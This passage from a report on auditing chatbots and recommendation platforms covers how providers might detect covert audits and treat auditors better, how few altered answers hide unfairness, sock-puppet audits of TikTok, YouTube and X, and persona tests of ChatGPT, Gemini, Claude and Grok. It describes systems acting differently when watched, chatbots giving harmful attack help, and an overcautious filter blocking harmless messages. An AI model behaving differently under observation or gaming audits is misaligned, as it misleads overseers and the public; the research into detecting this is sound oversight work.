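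Independence is a strong assumption, because one person's messages resemble each other. The tenth polished message from an account therefore provides less information than the first. If scores from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, 100 queries raise the AUC from 0.55 to only about 0.65, and further queries barely help. But similarity can also expose an audit, just as repetitive prompts helped expose the copying campaigns against Claude.

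Srivastava proves a limit that assumes independence but not normal distributions. If V is the distance for one query, the distance for m queries is at most 1 − (1 − V)^m. If an auditor keeps V at 0.01 and sends ten queries from an account that the provider can't link to any other, the distance is at most 0.096. The provider's detection rate for such accounts can then exceed its false-positive rate by at most 9.6 percentage points.

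A provider also has to answer an account's first queries before it sees the later ones. If it grows suspicious gradually, the account's early answers should resemble those the public gets more closely than its late answers do. An auditor who asks questions in random order can look for this drift, although a chatbot that adapts to its users might also cause it.

### Why false positives cost a cheating provider little

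Audit queries can be recognized even when they are a small share of traffic. Suppose auditors send 1,000 of one million queries, and a detector flags 83% of audit queries (t = 0.83) and 20% of ordinary ones (f = 0.2). It flags 830 audit queries and nearly 200,000 ordinary ones, so only about 0.4% of its flags are correct. A company could not use this detector to ban auditors without also losing a fifth of its customers.

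A company that gives better advice to users it flags as auditors can tolerate flagging some ordinary customers by mistake, because those customers only get good advice. Volkswagen could tolerate similar errors. If the company's commission is proportional to the number of people it misadvises, wrongly flagging 20% of ordinary customers still leaves it with 80% of the gain. Uber's Greyball, by contrast, refused rides to the people it flagged, so each mistake could lose Uber a fare.

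False positives slightly reduce the gap that ordinary renters experience. With a false-positive rate of f, that gap is (1 − f)d, while the audit measures (1 − t)d. The audit therefore understates the gap by (t − f)d, which can't exceed V × d. With the detector above, ordinary renters face a gap of 8 points and the audit measures less than 2. If the auditor's queries were indistinguishable from ordinary ones, t would equal f, and the audit would measure the renters' gap correctly no matter how many queries the provider flagged.

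Donated conversations meet that condition almost by definition, because they are ordinary queries. The provider flags them only at the false-positive rate, and they show the 8-point gap that people experienced. The condition fails if donors change how they use the chatbot because they plan to donate the record. Donors may also differ from other users. If enough donors had asked about debt, a researcher could compare the answers they received with those from an audit. If the questions and the people were similar, a much smaller gap in the audit would suggest that the provider had recognised the audit.

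### Comparing disclosed and covert runs

An auditor can extend the two-account comparison to a whole audit by running it once with the provider's knowledge and once without. Ferrara says that after the Volkswagen case, regulators made the equivalent comparison standard for cars, checking laboratory results against results on the road.

The disclosed run has little value alone if the provider might cheat. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues consider a platform that gives regulators a special interface for audits. The platform knows the questions and the measure of fairness, so it can choose answers that pass and are consistent with one another. Regulators can't detect this through that interface alone, however many queries they send.

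A provider that recognises an audit may not have to change many answers to distort it. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number of changes for a test that compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. To shrink the gap between the groups by g, a provider must change at least g × n answers, where n is the number of queries in the smaller group. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, changing two answers can shrink the gap by one percentage point. Erasing the 10-point gap between homeowners and renters would take about 40 changes among 784 answers.

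In the covert run, the provider must recognise the audit queries before it can treat them differently. The company in the earlier example mentions counselling to 90% of the people it recognises as auditors and 40% of everyone else, so the auditor measures a rate of 90% in the disclosed run. If the company recognises none of the covert queries, the covert rate is 40%, and about a dozen queries in each run would usually reveal the difference. If it recognises 80% of them, the covert rate is also 80%, and the auditor needs about 200 queries in each run.

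In general, the difference between the two runs is (1 − t)s, where t is the share of covert queries the provider recognises and s is the improvement that recognition brings. The difference is zero if the provider gives recognised queries no special treatment (s = 0) or if it recognises every covert query (t = 1). The comparison can't distinguish these cases, so an auditor who finds no difference can clear the provider only by assuming a value for t. Suppose the data rule out a difference of more than 3 points. If the provider recognised at most half of the covert queries, special treatment adds at most 6 points. If it might have recognised 95% of them, special treatment could add as much as 60.

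A difference in results is stronger evidence, but only after the auditor has ruled out differences between the products as the cause. When Zhu and colleagues checked a version of the Mistral model on a commercial service, one of the older tests they used for comparison flagged a discrepancy every time because each answer was missing a space at the start. Once they restored the space, the test flagged a discrepancy only about 21% of the time.

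A chatbot leaderboard provides a harder case. According to Ferrara, in April 2025 Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick, so the ranking didn't describe the model that the public received. Ferrara classifies this as a defeat device. How well Meta concealed the swap is debatable, since the submitted model's name contained the word "experimental". LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its rules had not matched what it expected, and it tightened the rules.

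To be comparable, the disclosed and covert runs should use the same product and the same kind of account, and take place on the same days. If the auditor discloses a list of questions and then sends the same list covertly, the provider can recognise the wording. The auditor can avoid this by dividing one large pool of questions at random between the two runs, though this adds some random variation.

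Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show how to proceed when the two sources don't match perfectly. In their example, a regulator's interface to a hiring tool has a field for gender, but the public form accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. Some pairs will therefore mismatch even if the platform is honest. If an honest platform would produce mismatches in a share q of pairs, the number of mismatches among N pairs follows a binomial distribution with mean Nq. The auditor suspects manipulation only if the count is too high to be chance.

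They tested this on census records with a simulated platform that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Its model gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men. To reach the required 80%, the platform altered about 32% of women's unfavourable predictions on the regulator's interface. With names that revealed gender correctly 94.2% of the time, the auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries. Cross-checking about 340 caught it essentially always, but left fewer queries for measuring the unfairness.

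The auditor has to estimate q, the rate at which the platform's two interfaces naturally disagree, without the platform's help. A platform that could influence the estimate would claim a rate about as high as the one its manipulation produces, and the test would find nothing. A chatbot provider could make a similar claim, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. The auditor can check that claim by sending each question several times within each run.

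The method also assumes that the platform doesn't recognise the auditor on the public interface, so the comparison still depends on disguise. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing network addresses and imitating users' behaviour to make recognition harder.

If an auditor finds a difference, Ferrara proposes looking for its trigger by varying one possible cue at a time, such as the wording, the account details or hints that someone is watching, while keeping the task the same. If the behaviour changes sharply with one cue and hardly at all with the others, that cue is probably the trigger. Ferrara hasn't tested the procedure, and it would miss any trigger the auditor didn't think to vary.

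### Auditing with prior knowledge

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) try to do without disguise. They assume the worst case, in which the platform detects every audit query and sees all of them before answering any. The auditor's protection is independent knowledge of the right answers.

A hypothetical lender uses a model that wrongly predicts repayment for 15% of past borrowers and approves one group much less often than another. The auditor has these borrowers' records and knows who repaid. To look fair, the lender changes some decisions during the audit, but many of the changed decisions are wrong, and the error rate rises to 20%. If the auditor tolerates an error rate of up to 17%, the lender fails. If the auditor has to tolerate 25% because honest lenders make that many mistakes, the manipulation goes unnoticed.

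The auditor's records must stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that are plausible and fair. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor could have condemned the platform without asking it anything. A public dataset therefore gives no protection against this. An earlier theoretical paper, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), assumes instead that the auditor knows which family of models the platform uses. The platform knows this too, and the paper leaves open whether robust auditing is possible in practice.

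Even with private records, the auditor's chance of catching the platform depends on δ, which measures how far the correct answers are from satisfying the fairness standard, and τ, the error the auditor tolerates. If the correct answers are perfectly fair, δ is zero and so is the calculated chance, because the platform can move towards fairness without moving away from the truth. As τ shrinks towards δ, the chance approaches certainty. The calculation assumes that all models within the tolerated error are equally likely, which the auditor cannot check.

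The team tested four standard methods for making a model fairer, but applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. On census data about employment and photographs of celebrities, a platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The team then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples. As the number of examples grew, the gap a platform could hide fell to zero on the task of deciding whether a celebrity was smiling. It did not fall to zero on the other tasks, because even unmanipulated models made enough mistakes that altered answers could pass as ordinary errors.

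This is a serious limit for chatbots. People mostly agree on whether someone is smiling, but competent advisers may disagree about whether someone should consolidate a debt, so an auditor has to tolerate a wide range of answers. The method also requires the auditor's labels to be right. It applies to only one occasion, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that a platform can change its model after the audit.

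*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explores whether an auditor could learn from examples to spot dishonest answers. It trains a detector on about 1,050 artificial models, some of whose answers belong to a different question. The detector then judges single answers from models it wasn't trained on. These models make yes-or-no decisions from five numbers, a much simpler task than holding a conversation about debt.

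Godinot and colleagues reduce the need for a private dataset by planting a few questions whose honest answers the auditor already knows. The auditor catches the provider if it changes any of them. With k planted questions among n, and m changed answers, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is now the chance that the provider fails to recognise a planted question. Take q = 0.8 and 20 planted questions. If the provider changes 40 of 784 answers to hide the 10-point gap, the auditor catches it about 57% of the time. If it changes two of 400, the figure is only 8%.

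To force the provider to change more answers, they hide the audit inside a larger set of questions. The provider first commits to answers for the whole set. The auditor then retrieves a random sample with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone fetch entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. Because the provider can't see the sample, it has to falsify a larger proportion of answers as a safety margin, in case the sample looks worse than the whole set. Enlarging the set doesn't by itself increase that proportion. Their formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass reliably, so a provider willing to take more risk could change fewer.

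In calculations on three datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of catching a provider that concealed half its unfairness. On a dataset of hateful posts, where one group supplied only about 8% of the examples, the chance stayed very small even with 50 planted questions.

This scheme requires the provider to take part, so it suits a regulator better than a consumer organisation. It also needs questions with a known honest answer. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these answers from crowdworkers or from the provider's public interface, but the interface works only if the provider doesn't recognise the person asking. A chatbot that mentions counselling in four answers out of ten has no single honest answer, so an auditor would have to plant the same question many times and compare rates, which requires the sample sizes calculated above.

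## Sock-puppet audits of search, video and social platforms

Researchers compared matched accounts on search engines, video sites and social networks before anyone tried it on a chatbot. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms that the public uses, of which 25 examined search, 12 advertising and 8 recommendations. A search audit can be fairly simple, since the auditor sends a query and gets back a page of results. A recommendation feed depends on what the account has already watched, liked or followed, so the auditor has to build that history before comparing feeds.

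### One audit, step by step

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues tested whether TikTok showed Democratic and Republican viewers equally partisan videos during the 2024 US election campaign (*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, 2026). They chose TikTok because its algorithm selects almost everything in the main feed, For You.

The team first defined seven personas, all possible voters aged 22 to 24. Six watched either Democratic or Republican videos, with one of each in New York, Texas and Georgia. The seventh, in Georgia, was neutral and started with no political viewing. Every week the team created 21 new accounts, three for each persona, under random combinations of common American names. Each account had its own phone, with a location and network address that matched its state.

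To build a viewing history, each partisan account then watched up to 400 videos, for one minute each, from channels that supported its party, and stayed idle for a day. For the rest of the week it watched ten videos an hour from the For You feed, and the team recorded what TikTok recommended.

Within a state, the Democratic and Republican accounts were meant to differ only in the videos in their history. To control for popularity, the team paired each Democratic channel with a Republican one that had similar numbers of followers and likes. But eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones tended to belong to independent creators, and TikTok's algorithm may respond to that difference as well as to party.

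Even identical accounts see different videos, so an auditor has to measure this noise. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two accounts at the same time with the same settings and behaviour. They scored each pair of videos by the number of hashtags the two shared, divided by the number of distinct hashtags across both. The average similarity between the two accounts' feeds was 10%, compared with 35% in the 2022 study they were replicating. Comparing one Democratic account with one Republican one would therefore show large differences even if TikTok ignored politics. The gap between the parties has to exceed the variation among accounts of the same kind. Ibrahim and colleagues ran three accounts of each kind at once and repeated the experiment for 27 weeks.

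They had three language models classify the videos by party, using transcripts, which existed for about 23% of the videos. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, mostly attacks on Democrats. Republican videos were more popular on some measures, but Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that this lead would have to be 9.4 times as large to explain the gap. They couldn't determine whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the gap.

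### Invented and borrowed histories on YouTube

The largest of these audits used more than 100,000 puppets. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, first estimated each video's political slant from the Twitter users who had shared it. If those users followed R prominent figures on the right and L on the left, the slant was

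(R − L) / (R + L),

which runs from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). The team divided this scale into five bands. Each puppet watched 100 random videos from one band, for 30 seconds each. The team recorded its homepage, then had it play whatever YouTube recommended next, up to 20 videos deep.

The top homepage recommendation came from the puppet's own band 58% of the time for very-left puppets and 65.5% for very-right ones. Following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme, with the average slant for very-right puppets rising only from 0.77 to 0.79. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% to a peak of 2.5%, and about 36% of puppets received at least one. The published version of the paper reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity. This is a more cautious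 conclusion than that of an earlier version, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, which concluded that YouTube directs users to increasingly radical content.

Haroon and colleagues' puppets were browser sessions with no Google account, because creating 100,000 accounts was not feasible and YouTube can personalise through cookies anyway. Another audit, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used only 360 bots but gave each one a new account, a common name and its own phone number. Its title contradicts Haroon and colleagues' results, which suggested a bias to the right. The two audits also classified videos differently, so the use of accounts may not explain the disagreement.

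Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded. They selected 125 sequences of 120 videos each, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare.

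For each sequence, four signed-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same viewing history for all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage. The team repeated most of these experiments because even identical bots receive different recommendations.

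On average, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube recommends partisan videos to puppets with partisan histories, but they had no real viewers to compare the puppets with. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the real viewers chose videos that were even more partisan than the ones YouTube's suggestions led to.

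A second experiment suggests how long an artificial history keeps affecting recommendations. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching a moderate viewer's videos, and within about 30 videos the sidebar showed nearly no trace of the old preference. The homepage changed more slowly, especially when the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos rather than 30. An auditor may therefore need a longer history to affect one part of a service than another.

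Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that how closely recommendations resemble the viewing history depends on whether the user is signed in, so Haroon and colleagues' results might not hold for people who sign in.

### Language models that run the accounts

A replayed history is realistic, but the bot can't react to anything new. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, OpenAI's GPT-4o played 14 personas on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. Their traits were drawn from census and political survey data. Software sent GPT-4o each post that appeared, along with a description of the persona, and GPT-4o chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half in X's algorithmic feed and half in its chronological one.

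The audit also separated who the user appears to be from how the user behaves, two things that usually change together. The plan gave every persona 80 accounts, all with the same description for GPT-4o. Twenty showed X the persona's own details, and three further groups of twenty each changed one detail that X could see or infer: location, age or gender. An account could thus carry a pensioner's date of birth while GPT-4o went on behaving like someone in their thirties. If Y is some feature of the posts an account receives, b is its behaviour, and a₀ and a₁ are two values of the visible detail, the audit estimates

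E[Y | a₁, b] − E[Y | a₀, b].

Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and right-leaning posts were 23% more common. Left-leaning posts showed no significant increase. Changing a persona's age, location or gender had little effect on average, but the effects ran in opposite directions for different personas. Of 252 individual effects, 26 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests of all the personas found an effect on every outcome. Similarly, if a chatbot treated older homeowners better and older renters worse, an audit that looked only at age might find nothing.

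### Whether artificial accounts behave like people

X's complaint that the Media Matters tester behaved as few users do applies to sock puppets too. Researchers call this a problem of ecological validity, and people's browsing records provide good evidence for it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about 66% of the histories they sampled consisted almost entirely of centrist news and only 1.12% were mostly far-right. They criticise earlier work for giving bots far higher concentrations of extreme content than any real user watches. Haroon and colleagues' very-right puppets watched 100 very-right videos in a row.

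People also don't accept every recommendation. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their puppets always did, and that they had no data on what real users click. Their 2022 version cites a study of 915 people's browsing in which 9.2% watched a video from an extremist channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations that people followed came from such channels. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 36% of puppets that received a problematic recommendation, since people can receive a recommendation without clicking on it, but it does suggest that the puppets' route through YouTube is unusual.

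Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months replicating earlier TikTok audits, partly because published code was incomplete or missing. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in early 2025 the replication found that watch time did. TikTok may have changed since the earlier studies, but small changes in the puppets' interests or actions could also alter the findings, as could the choice of similarity measure. By a strict measure, accounts in different countries had far less in common than accounts in the same country. By a looser one, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, the similarity was about 65% across countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

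Sock puppets run by a language model can also behave unlike real users. In more than 243,000 decisions, GPT-4o opened the replies to 57% of the posts it saw, liked about 6% and followed 13 authors. Few people probably open replies that often and follow so few accounts. The instructions had encouraged it to react to at least one post in five, and it reacted to about 63%.

The researchers who audited X reply that GPT-4o doesn't need to imitate people accurately for their comparison to work, as long as every copy of a persona behaves the same way and realistically enough for X to start personalising. If odd behaviour affects the results of both groups equally, its effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one result from the other. Reaction rates were indeed almost equal across the four groups, between 62.5% and 63.7%.

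This is a good reply to the charge that unrealistic puppets can't reveal unequal treatment. It is less useful for estimating how large the inequality is for real people, because odd behaviour can also change how much the platform relies on a trait. Suppose X uses a person's age mainly when it has little other data about them. Accounts that react to most posts soon provide plenty of other data, so X doesn't use their age, and the audit misses an effect on people who mostly scroll. The subtraction doesn't correct for this. It also doesn't help with claims about levels, such as how many toxic posts an ordinary user sees.

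Evidence from real users can support those claims. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content that favoured their own party. That agrees with the puppets' results, although the sample was not representative and people's memories of a feed are imprecise. Replaying real users' histories gives stronger support, but it is possible only where someone has already recorded them.

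### Blocked accounts and bot checks

Platforms removed or refused many of these accounts.

| Audit | Planned or attempted | Losses | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, TikTok | 567 week-long runs | 244 runs unusable | Suspensions, internet failures and other runs with too few videos |
| *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, X | 1,120 accounts | 294 accounts never deployed | Failed verification at sign-up |
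| Mosnar and colleagues, TikTok | About 40 accounts, judging by the design | 5 banned during the audit, 15 afterwards | Possibly network addresses in the wrong country |

Mosnar and colleagues had to drop Italy from their study because TikTok banned accounts there so quickly. Tighter bot detection ended data collection by Ibrahim and colleagues after 11 November 2024. They had already left the neutral persona out of New York and Texas because running more phones at once would have increased the risk of detection.

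Like other fraud screening, these bans don't show that a platform recognised an auditor, and the auditor can at least see that something has gone wrong. Bans can still bias the results if one group loses more accounts than another. On X, accounts that got through sign-up stayed active for about 13 days on average, with no significant difference between groups. On TikTok, most of the later bans hit accounts that had only watched videos, without liking or following anything.

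A platform could also leave an account running and quietly ignore what it does. To check for this, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their bot accounts. The viewing histories matched the bots' logs almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The team found the same gap for ordinary accounts that used only the website, which suggests that the cause was not a hidden restriction on bots. Likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared normally. The finding that watching matters more than following might therefore reflect a fault in the website, because the algorithm may never have received the follows.

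Accounts that survive are valuable, so some auditors reuse them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues created more than 150 Google accounts and cleared each one's viewing history before its next experiment. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) also cleared histories between experiments. This seemed to reset the recommendations, but it may not remove the company's own records of past activity. An account that imitates a far-right viewer one week and a moderate the next could also look suspicious.

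### From clicks to conversations

An auditor of chatbots can adopt much of this, including matched accounts, identical controls, a count of the accounts lost from each group, and a request for the provider's records after the audit. Disguise is harder because a chat message contains much more information than a click. GPT-4o had four possible responses to a post on X, and its "like" was the same as anyone else's. A message to a chatbot has a length, a vocabulary, a tone and perhaps some spelling mistakes. If one language model writes the messages for forty personas, they may share habits of phrasing that link the accounts even when the phones and network addresses don't.

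Replaying a real person's history also works less well with chatbots. A sock puppet can watch the same 60 videos in the same order whatever YouTube recommends along the way. But if a real customer's second message to a chatbot was "What are the fees on the second one?", it makes sense only after an answer that listed at least two loans. If the chatbot answers the first message differently in the replay, the second may no longer make sense, which could also reveal the test.

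Changing one trait while keeping behaviour the same is also harder with a chatbot. The X audit could change an account's date of birth without changing what the account did. Chatbot users often reveal that they rent their home by saying so, and renters may also ask about different things and describe their debts differently. An auditor who changes only the word "homeowner" to "renter" can compare the two messages cleanly, but few renters may write the second one.

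## Persona accounts used to test chatbots

Auditors have run persona accounts on chatbots, even though chat messages are harder to fake than clicks. The largest recent field tests looked for dangerous advice, and the testers had the same access as any customer. These tests weren't designed to find out whether providers would notice them, although some providers' reactions offer hints. Other researchers have compared the answers that different kinds of account receive, and their results suggest that an empty account can give a misleading picture of what the public gets.

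### Invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Their testers posed as teenagers and worked through 18 scenarios about planning violence. According to Steel, Owen and Bridgman's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped, and 76% of responses contained harmful help.

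A provider can learn a persona's age from the birthdate on the account or from the conversation. Steel and colleagues checked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI and found that none verifies age at sign-up, so a tester can pose as a teenager just by entering a false birthdate or ticking a box. But Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so an account for a 13-year-old persona needs an adult's birthdate, which conflicts with the persona's messages.

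In January 2026, after the CCDH test, OpenAI began rolling out a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It uses signals including the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, or the prediction is uncertain, the account gets restricted settings, which an adult can lift with a live selfie or an identity document.

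This system could mislead auditors whose personas are adults. A new account offers few signals, so the prediction may well be uncertain, and the auditor would then be testing a stricter chatbot than most adults use. The auditor can't correct the mistake with a selfie, because the persona isn't a real person. OpenAI hasn't published the model's error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

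Meta ran a much larger project that used invented teenagers to test its rivals' chatbots, as WIRED revealed in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026), a company called Covalen managed hundreds of contractors, who created under-18 accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They sent prompts and images and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which finished in August 2025, had more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active in April 2026. Outlets disagree about the number of accounts, so the number of prompts is a safer measure of the project's size.

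The personas seem to have had little detail. One spreadsheet listed each false profile's name, throwaway email address, password and birth date. Hundreds of people operated the accounts, so the timing of messages was probably more varied than if a single program had sent them. Even so, the throwaway addresses and thousands of messages on the same few dangerous subjects would have given a provider plenty of evidence to link the accounts. The total volume was less than 0.3% of the exchanges in the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported.

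The Next Web reports that none of the three companies knew about the testing, but the companies themselves claimed less. Google said it had not approved the testing and did not know its purpose, and that its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter, and Character.AI complained of a breach of its terms of service. A company could truthfully say it never authorised a test even if its systems had flagged the accounts months earlier.

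### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*, whose subtitle calls the work covert testing. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users. The Albanian outlet Albeu adds in *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun* (2026) that the users they played were meant to know little about AI.

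MeriTalk (2026) reported that GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web-traffic data. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about the electrical grid. The tests triggered safeguards on all four, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the platforms.

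The companies' systems reacted in several ways besides refusing. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that both platforms in the grid scenario removed information they had already provided. An auditor who relied on the provider's stored history would have lost that evidence, so saving each answer as it arrives is safer.

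None of this shows that a company recognised GAO. The account seemed to belong to someone planning an attack, so a company would have good reason to suspend it even without suspecting a test. The suspension also came too late to change the results.

OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. By OpenAI's count, three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and the new model refused the prompts that had led to them. GAO was testing whether an attacker could get the information at all, so those three responses matter even though they are less than 1% of the 325. Because OpenAI knew which prompts GAO had used, the rerun was a disclosed test and is weak evidence of how the new model would respond to an unknown investigator with different questions.

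Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. It may not have found the investigators' accounts in its own logs, where it could have read the prompts, or it may have wanted GAO's assessment of the answers as well.

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that its moderation policies differ between users, and that GAO's paid American accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. An auditor using a free or foreign account might have encountered different safeguards on Grok. This is an ordinary commercial distinction, like Meta's different treatment of trusted advertising agencies.

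### McGill's automated accounts

Steel and colleagues at McGill University audited chatbots in May and June 2026 to inform a Canadian bill on online safety. One language model played a determined user who sought a prohibited kind of answer over up to 20 turns, and another scored the chatbot's replies. The team tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through the API and the public website, and Meta AI through its website only. They tried ten kinds of harmful request on each of these seven setups, three times in English and three times in French, which produced 420 valid conversations.

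On the websites, an automated browser operated free accounts with no initial history. Meta AI was the only product with frequent visible blocks, which ended 87% of its conversations. Meta AI often blocked a harmless opening message and then locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues attribute this to an overcautious filter, but an account with many earlier hostile conversations might look suspicious whatever it sends next, and the audit couldn't separate these explanations. The researchers mention no suspensions by any of the four companies.

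Each account was new only for its first conversation. All four products have memory features that let earlier chats influence later ones, and the team often could not turn them off. By the end, an account's history might consist of dozens of attempts to obtain harmful material, unlike that of almost any real customer. The team searched the transcripts for explicit references to earlier chats and found none, but memory can affect an answer without the chatbot mentioning it.

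Creating a new account for every conversation would have avoided the problem. Steel and colleagues judged this impractical because Google and Meta in particular require phone verification and check devices and behaviour when someone creates an account.

The model that played the user also made mistakes. The team discarded about 42% of attempted conversations, some because the model wrote in the wrong language and others because its wording revealed the test. Any messages already sent remained in the provider's records, and perhaps in the account's memory, even though the auditor's results excluded them.

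### What a provider's silence shows

When a provider does nothing to an account, an auditor may conclude that the disguise worked. This is weak evidence. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider will notice, and that a provider that notices visibly reacts one time in ten. After a test with no visible reaction, the probability that the provider noticed is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

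The provider's silence has barely changed the auditor's estimate of whether it has noticed the accounts. Silence would be informative only if providers nearly always reacted to what they noticed, and they have reasons not to. A company might prefer to watch an account, or might decide that the account doesn't warrant action. A company that intended to deceive the auditor would have to keep quiet.

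Outsiders may learn little at the time about how a company handles a flagged account, as a case unrelated to auditing shows. Before a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

The answers can be more informative than the silence. A provider that recognised a test and wanted to pass it would have made its chatbot refuse, so the harmful answers that CCDH and GAO received are evidence that the providers weren't protecting themselves in those conversations, though they may still have noticed the accounts. A good result is harder to interpret. Meta AI gave fully harmful answers in only 5% of the McGill conversations, which could mean that the product is cautious or that Meta had recognised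 the test. Nothing in the audit suggests the second explanation, but the audit couldn't rule it out.

These tests are also a poor guide to what would happen in an audit of debt advice. Providers have systems for detecting people who ask about bombs, and these can also catch an investigator who does so, but questions about credit cards don't trigger them. To find the consumer organisation, a provider would have to look for auditors specifically, and none of these tests shows how well it could do that.

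### The same questions from 800 real accounts

A persona account can go undetected and still produce misleading results, because a real customer's account has a different history. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared real accounts with API requests that carried no history.

They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up a quarter of the participants. Each participant logged in, pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey, with instructions to open a new chat for every prompt. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants, credit cards and companies. Two were multiple-choice medical questions from MMLU, a knowledge test,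 and two came from ETHICS, a test of basic moral judgement.

The team then sent the same prompts through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked which companies the user might like, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API answers but only 35% of the answers from real accounts, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. An auditor who used only the API would have concluded that the chatbots recommended these two companies to almost everyone.

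Wang and colleagues measured variety over 100 answers from each group. They counted the distinct recommendations, measured how often the five most popular ones appeared, and calculated the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is option i's share of all 500 recommendations. If every answer lists the same five companies, H is ln 5, or about 1.61. If no company appears twice, H is ln 500, or about 6.21. On all nine questions and by all three measures, the real accounts received more varied recommendations than the API gave.

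They also tried to imitate real users by placing three kinds of simulated history before the question. Two of these used WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT.

| Simulation | What the model received before the question | Variety of recommendations, compared with real accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Lower |
| Random history | A randomly chosen WildChat conversation of more than four turns | Lower |
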